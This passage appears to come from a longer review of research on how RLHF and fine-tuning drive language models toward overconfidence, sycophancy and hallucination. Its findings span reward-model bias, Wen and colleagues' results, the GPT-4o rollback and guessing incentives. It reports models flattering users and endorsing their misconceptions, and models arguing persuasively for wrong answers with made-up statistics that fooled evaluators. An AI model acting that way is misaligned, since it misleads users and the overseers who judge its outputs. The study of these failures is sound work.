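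The reward model's scores had the same order but much larger gaps. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose a plain opening over a hedged one more than 99% of the time, but the data show only a slight preference. The model was scoring fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the gap probably overstates the penalty on a full response. The rater data have weaknesses too. Hedged responses may have been wrong or vague more often, which would give raters good reason to reject some of them, and one of the four datasets is synthetic.

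Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues also found that OpenAI's base model davinci and its instruction-tuned successor text-davinci-002 produced more hedges than phrases of certainty, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, produced more phrases of certainty than hedges. LLaMA-2 base and chat models differed in the same way. In the nine chat models they tested in 2023, only 5% of answers included any phrase about how certain the answer was, unless the prompt encouraged it. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

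Early overconfidence can have lasting effects on users. In a 50-round version of the capital-city game, some participants saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when the assistant's tone matched its accuracy, these participants made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had instead seen five hedged correct answers.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

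*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward scores when answer quality is held fixed. The researchers took responses from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy, even when the response was the worse one of its pair. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, the models picked the worse response much more often than before. A model trained with DPO had the same bias when used as a reward model.

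The bias matches how models change during training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the verbalised confidence scores of two instruction-tuned models covered a range of values. After PPO or DPO, nearly all the scores were near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. PPO-M retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ each carrying a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. It minimises the average of

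$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If a response scores one point below average, stating 90% confidence lowers its score by 0.8 points, and stating 10% raises it by 0.8.

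These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answers without written reasoning. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
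| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Leng and colleagues' figures for this model don't support their claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse than instruction tuning alone. Without written reasoning, ordinary PPO has a lower ECE than instruction tuning on four of the six test sets. The harm appears when training prompts ask for a confidence score, because the reward model's bias can then affect how those scores are rewarded. PPO with these prompts has a higher ECE than instruction tuning on five of the six sets.

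Both repairs reduce the ECE with little or no loss of accuracy, and they score about the same as ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. But the AUC stays below 0.6. PPO-C brings average confidence close to average accuracy, but that confidence is still of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, and PPO-M uses the raters' choices. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, either method will reward the model for stating it confidently.

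### When RLHF makes errors harder to spot

Besides using tone, a model can win approval by arguing better for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. They trained small models (Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B) with PPO, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes and could write and run tests. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgments.

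For reading, they trained one reward model on judgments that people had made without a time limit and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too little human data, so they rewarded a program if it passed its two simplest tests. This reward agreed with the students' judgments about as well as the students agreed with one another.

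| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three conditions. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

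Before RLHF, the models often argued for wrong answers incoherently, sometimes defending one option and then choosing the other. After RLHF, their arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, made-up statistics convinced an evaluator that the wrong answer was right. The programs the models wrote became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

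When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was to blame, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The effects may not be as large in other settings, because the models were small and three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly. A reward based on two simple tests is also easy to exploit, even if it is a fair imitation of what the students did.

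### Agreement with the user

Raters can also see, without checking any facts, whether a response agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured how much this affected raters' choices in 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression fitted to these labels correctly predicted which response the rater chose about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

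Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but even a preference this small can have a large effect on the trained model, depending on $\beta$. A preference of 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24. With $\beta = 1$, this bonus raises a behaviour from 50% to 56% of responses, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the share rises to 92%.

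Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. 95% of the time, it scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction. That comparison favored the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no reasons. The model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

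Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on arguments became more biased by whether the user liked them, and it repeated more of the user's mistakes. But using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

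Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $g$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under the exact solution, the rate of endorsement changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\big]}$$

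The rate of endorsement rises exactly when endorsements have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than the other responses. Comparing average rewards is enough when training is weak (large $\beta$), but a few very high scores can decide the result when it is strong (small $\beta$). Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 4. Corrections have the higher average, and a model that endorsed the belief half the time before training will endorse it 48% of the time with $\beta = 4$, but 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on average and still make the trained model more sycophantic.

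In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards that favoured agreement were common and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour moved. The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. This penalty holds sycophancy at the starting model's level but can't remove what was already there.

The amount of sycophancy present before post-training depends on the kind. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages, mostly with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, even base models moved towards it, and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. But when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's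 right", the base models the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base.

Preference training doesn't always cause this. OLMo 2 gave in more often after instruction tuning, and the rate rose again after DPO and again in the final model. In Tülu 3, the instruction-tuned version gave in most often, and DPO reduced the rate. A reward model can't have caused that problem directly, but Tülu 3's instruction data was mostly machine-written and could have passed on habits from models trained with RLHF. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read each answer from a single token, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

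They also found that post-training made models hold their first answers much more firmly, while accuracy changed little on three of the four datasets. A model that rarely changes its answer when the prompt contains a wrong suggestion may therefore just be more confident, including about its mistakes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, also criticize such measurements because researchers don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

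### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

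The checks before release also relied partly on approval. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is useful evidence because it involved a major product rather than a small research model. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so its account can't establish how much the ratings contributed. The reported harm was also mostly flattery and bad encouragement, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors.

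### Expert raters and AI assistance

Much of this evidence comes from raters who lacked time, knowledge or the means to look things up. Companies can hire specialists, give them more time and let them use tools, so the results might have little bearing on models trained on better feedback.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much better the raters would have to be. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged one 88% of the time when they miss the error and 5% of the time when they catch it. If the reward model can't distinguish the errors raters will catch from those they will miss, it learns the average of these preferences. Once raters catch about 46% of errors, that average falls below 50% and training favours the hedged answer. Experts checking questions in their own field could plausibly catch that many.

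Training changes the errors that raters have to catch. In the reading task with untimed judgments, Wen and colleagues' evaluators withheld approval from 59% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and from only 35% afterwards. A team of raters that is good enough at the start may not remain so, and developers would have to keep testing it on the newest model's mistakes.

That condition also shows that removing the time limit for the people whose judgments train the reward model isn't sufficient, because RLHF still made the errors more convincing. However, the evaluators who were misled had three minutes. The same outputs might not have fooled people with time to read the whole passage, and groups of three to five people without time limits had supplied the task's correct answers. The programming result is more worrying for expert rating, because those evaluators had relevant skills and could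 run the code. But they were students with ten minutes per program, and Wen and colleagues say they didn't study how the effect varies with evaluators' ability.

OpenAI's expert testers did better than its users at noticing a problem with GPT-4o, though they didn't identify it as sycophancy. They judged the model's general behaviour over long use, which is a different task from choosing between two answers to a factual question. Their advantage may have come as much from time spent with the model as from expertise.

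AI systems could help raters by criticising answers, writing tests or arguing for opposing sides. Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 preference model selected less sycophantic answers when the conversation began with the user asking for truthful responses, which suggests that a model may be able to recognise more errors than it penalises by default. But reward models are themselves language models, and those that Leng and colleagues tested gave the same answer a higher score when it came with a high confidence number. An AI assistant with the same bias could reinforce the rater's mistake. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for raters hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which RLHF made more common in their experiments.

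## The view that models learn to invent by imitating answers they do not know

Raters' preferences can't explain the extra wrong answers from BLOOMz, because BigScience tuned it only on examples. In an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that instruction tuning teaches a model to make things up whenever the example answers contain facts the model doesn't have. Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke, who interviewed him for the university. He expected reinforcement learning to fix the problem. Later experiments support much of his explanation, but they also show that whether reinforcement learning fixes the problem depends on what the reward measures.

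### Schulman's argument

In his talk, as summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to read answers off this graph. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns only to output what it has stored. Now suppose the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, which the pretraining text never mentioned. The model has no stored answer to read off, but training still pushes it to produce a title.

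Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains why training a model to imitate answers it does not know does harm. The model might memorise that one title, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Developers want it to generalise from its examples, and generalising from this one would teach it to answer without knowing.

The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Leo Gao noted in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that the human demonstrator may know more than the model that imitates them. The problem also arises when a stronger model writes the answers. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the stronger model could not answer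 them.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a model that knows the fact will usually score well, and one that doesn't will mostly guess wrong and score badly. The training signal therefore depends on what the model knows, without anyone having to find that out first. Schulman thought that models can often tell whether they know the answer to a simple question. He proposed using examples to teach models how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach them when to express it. Goldberg explains that the examples have to come first, because a reward can't encourage "I don't know" if the model never says it.

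Schulman did not think RLHF as OpenAI practised it was enough. Its reward model predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct that answer was. Raters often lacked the information to check a claim, so their approval depended on "what's convincing, what sounds right". His argument supports rewarding models for being right rather than for pleasing raters.

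One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's own results were evidence against this view. In the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the instruction-tuned models made things up less often than both the base models and the RLHF models. Another reader replied that instruction tuning did better than RLHF on this measure only at the largest model size. The measure counts invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the model doesn't need stored facts, so it can't settle a dispute about recall.

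### Learning new facts is slow and costs old ones

Other readers asked why the model wouldn't learn the missing fact, since training on the Han Solo question should make it more likely to answer "Solo" next time. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how readily a model learns new facts this way and what happens to the facts it had already learned.

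They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, and short factual questions built from the database Wikidata. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of four solved examples. Each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random, which makes 170 responses per question. They sorted the questions into four classes:

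| Class | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

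The researchers then trained the model on question sets of equal size but with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and it did worse than a model trained on the known examples alone. The gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

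A simple formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same ratio for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8% when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all the examples. The same pattern appeared, with a smaller effect, on seven kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning where unknown places are located made the model worse at naming who founded something.

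Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one class at a time:

| Training questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Training on facts the model half knew worked best, because it taught the model to recall such facts more reliably without losing the others. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining. They take the model's worse answers to unrelated questions as a sign that it has learned to give answers with no basis in what it knows, as Schulman's argument predicts.

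The bottom row of the table fits that reading poorly. When training on unknown facts stopped early, the model still got 95.6% of highly known questions right, but after 50 passes it got only 55.8% right. If it had only learned to guess when it lacks a fact, it should still have answered the questions it could answer before, so something had damaged its access to old facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains the errors as forgetting caused by interference between similar names. A model that learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A model that learned the same about "Loc_fcfb42" did not, even when it learned many such facts. Both models were trained to give answers they had no basis for, so imitation alone should have affected them equally. Other work reviewed in *Understanding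 New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also suggests that the effects of learning new facts spread, since newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues show that teaching new facts in this way causes errors, but their test can't show whether the model learned to guess or forgot what it knew, because it counts only right and wrong answers. In one variant, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered fewer than 60% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the ones it answered right, with no decline after longer training. Either explanation would predict this result, because this model never had to learn the new facts.

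### The answer a model falls back on

A more direct test of the habit is to keep the questions the same and change only the responses attached to unfamiliar ones. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B. They start from the observation that a model can reduce its training loss on questions it can't answer by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess":

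$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target answer or reward, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ is a single distribution of responses for all these questions. Suppose the training data includes questions about where 100 obscure people were born, and 40 of the answers are London. The best blind guess gives London a probability of 40% and "I don't know" a probability of zero, because none of the examples has "I don't know" as an answer. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess when it later met unfamiliar questions.

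They first tested this on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They trained one model on data where the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on data where those answers were always B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

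They repeated the test with trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" responses, but they were not matched to the unfamiliar questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. Training on "I don't know" therefore taught a model when to decline only if those responses were matched to unfamiliar questions.

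Reinforcement learning followed the same rule. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing scored better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining had no penalty, the model declined. This supports Schulman's claim that reinforcement learning can respond to what a model knows, but only when the reward for "I don't know" is higher than for a likely error.

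Reward models have the same weakness as the models they train. If a reward model's training data gives high scores to correct claims that the reward model can't verify, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which has learned facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't, and this reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar material. They trained a second on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. The unfamiliar claims in those texts were mostly false and had low scores, so the second reward model learned to score such claims low.

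| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on the model's own texts | 64% | 80% |

The last model made at least as many true claims as the instruction-tuned one and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the instruction-tuned model invented a furry yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The last model called it a series of short films with puppets, which is much closer but still slightly wrong, since it was a television show. The gains may be overstated, because the same automatic fact-checker labelled the training data for both reward models and scored the final texts. Kang and colleagues also trained each model for a single kind of task, and they say their account covers completely unfamiliar questions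 better than partly familiar ones.

### False statements on the way to a right answer

Goldberg expected made-up answers to get bad scores in the long run. That is less certain now that models write out long reasoning before they answer, because an outcome reward scores only the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward makes every token of that response more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

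Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain such statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set was trivia, and the other was about stories and articles that the models were first trained on in a further round of pretraining. For each training question with both right and wrong responses, they took a response with the right final answer and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They then wrote a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options and gave it to versions of the model saved before and after the relevant training step.

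Their memorisation score for a falsehood $h$ is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p(h)} \sum_{j=p(h)+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_{p(h)}, h)$$

$M_j$ is the model at point $j$ in training, $p(h)$ is the point at which it produced the falsehood, and $T$ is the end of training. The value of $a$ is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it picks another option. In practice the researchers used eight saved versions and the starting model. Suppose a model produces a falsehood between the second and third versions. The second version doesn't pick it, and five of the six later ones do, so the score is 5/6 − 0 = 0.83. If the second version had already picked it, the score would be 5/6 − 1 = −0.17. Because the score measures a change, a belief the model held all along doesn't count as memorised.

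These are the average scores over the six models, in percentage points:

| Where the falsehood appeared | Story questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that led to a right, rewarded answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Reasoning on questions outside the training set | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Reasoning that led to a wrong answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Over both sets, recall of rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points, while recall of falsehoods from questions outside training rose by 0.17. Recall of the rewarded falsehoods stayed high during a second pass through the data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the score on the story questions by only about half a point, and PPO gave much the same results as GRPO.

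In the trivia set, models memorised falsehoods they had retracted almost as strongly as those they had not, with a gap of at most 0.18 points in any model. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the statements into the two groups with about 90% accuracy, so sorting errors can hide only a small part of any real difference.

Memorisation was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's way of comparing responses may be the cause. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if six are right, each has an advantage of 0.58. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

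The researchers then replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above". After the reward, the models chose it less often, by 7.23 percentage points on average. This adds a specific mechanism to the wider loss of abstention that *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes to reinforcement learning. For falsehoods that had led to wrong answers, the models chose "None of the above" about 8 points more often than before. So reinforcement learning discourages invention when it leads to a wrong answer, as Schulman hoped, but encourages it when the answer happens to be right.

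An obvious response is to score the reasoning itself. The method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) assigns rewards to individual sentences. When it detects a hallucination, it cuts the reasoning there and lets the model continue from the sound part. But checking every sentence takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Atmakuru and Goyal also worry that penalising all false statements would discourage models from trying out ideas and rejecting them, which is useful in mathematics.

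### What a multiple-choice probe can show

Picking a false statement from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary use. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternatives for the story questions without seeing the story, and in the examples the researchers checked, none of them was the true answer. Often no true answer existed, because the model had invented the whole event. Before any reward, the models already picked the falsehood about 73% of the time on story questions and 40% on trivia, where chance would give 25%. The reward raised these rates by only a few points.

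Several checks suggest that those few points are real. Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores. After the reward, models also became much more likely to write the falsehood in response to the question, but only for falsehoods in the training set. In a sample of 200 trivia items, 39 included the true answer among the options. On these, one pass through the training data reduced true choices from 27 to 15 and raised false ones from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it shows models switching from a true answer they could recognise to their own false one.

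Meanwhile, the models' accuracy on new questions rose over two passes, by about 9 points for the stories and 3 for trivia. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the training had succeeded.

### Larger models and more data

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones in 2026. A model pretrained on far more text will have learned more of the facts in its instruction data, which leaves fewer unknown answers for it to imitate. Developers can also choose examples that match what the model learned in pretraining, as Gekhman and colleagues note Meta's team did for Llama 3. Stopping training early also limits the damage, though it may protect large models less if they memorise rare examples in fewer passes. Some unknown facts will remain however large the model is, because instruction data can cover events from after the pretraining text was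 collected.

Results for different sizes of Qwen3 give a rough indication that larger models produce fewer falsehoods but retain each one about as readily. In the trivia set, 42% of the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning sentences contained a false statement, compared with 27% for the 14-billion model and 29% for the 30-billion one, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. The memorisation scores, in the same order, were 3.19, 3.56 and 3.77, so they did not show a similar fall. If this pattern continues, a leading model would pick up fewer false beliefs in this way, mostly about obscure subjects where its reasoning still goes wrong.

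The amount also depends on how much of the reinforcement learning is about facts. In mathematics and programming, a discarded attempt rarely contains a claim about the world that anyone would ask about later. But Atmakuru and Goyal point out that developers also use outcome rewards on knowledge-heavy questions, citing DeepSeek-V3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano among other examples. The effect they found appeared after one pass through fewer than 4,000 questions, which is very little training by industry standards.

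## The view that scoring without a penalty for errors makes guessing pay

An outcome reward gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. Most of the public tests developers use to compare their models do the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models still bluff despite years of efforts to train them not to. On such a test, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know", so developers who compete on test scores will tend to end up with the model that guesses.

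Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and added an experiment on four leading models of 2025. Both versions begin with pretraining, to explain why a model produces false statements at all.

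### Why base models invent facts

In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur in millions of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out from other text a date it hasn't seen. But it has learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it produces one.

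*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calculates how often this should happen, using an old statistical estimate of how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 belong to species she saw only once, about 20% of her next sightings will be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for those people as often as the text does, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

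Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$h + \delta \;\ge\; s - \left(\frac{2}{w} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the share of the model's responses that are false, and $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears only once. The symbol $w$ stands for the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), which is 364 for a birthday. The remaining term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it considers likely and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. With a billion examples and $s = 0.2$, the two terms in brackets subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model's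 error rate is at least 19% minus $\delta$. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if it were large, training would reduce the loss by raising or lowering all those probabilities together.

The proof relies on an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can be used as a test of validity by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The researchers show that the model generates errors at least about twice as often as this test misclassifies statements, when half the statements are valid and half are random false ones. On birthdays absent from the training text, the test does no better than chance.

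The bound assumes error-free training text, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem. Adding "I don't know" to the text would not remove it either. For a person absent from its training text, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the text for such questions, and outputs a random date the rest of the time.

The bound does not cover some familiar hallucinations, such as invented books and articles. Real titles usually appear many times in the training text, in reference lists, catalogues and authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent false ones, though models often have. The researchers suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, because a network that must store many other things is a less reliable record of titles than a database.

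The bound also doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Post-training could move a language model closer to this by making it decline whenever it is unsure. Developers could also try changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong word. Vempala told IBM's online magazine, Think, that this might make models worse overall, because nobody fully understands why ordinary pretraining works as well as it does. That leaves post-training, which so far hasn't stopped models from hallucinating.

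### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 30% sure of its answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from declining to answer. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

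A penalty changes this. If an error costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and declining is better. In general, with a penalty $L$ and a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, the test has to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error.

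| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess at 30% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

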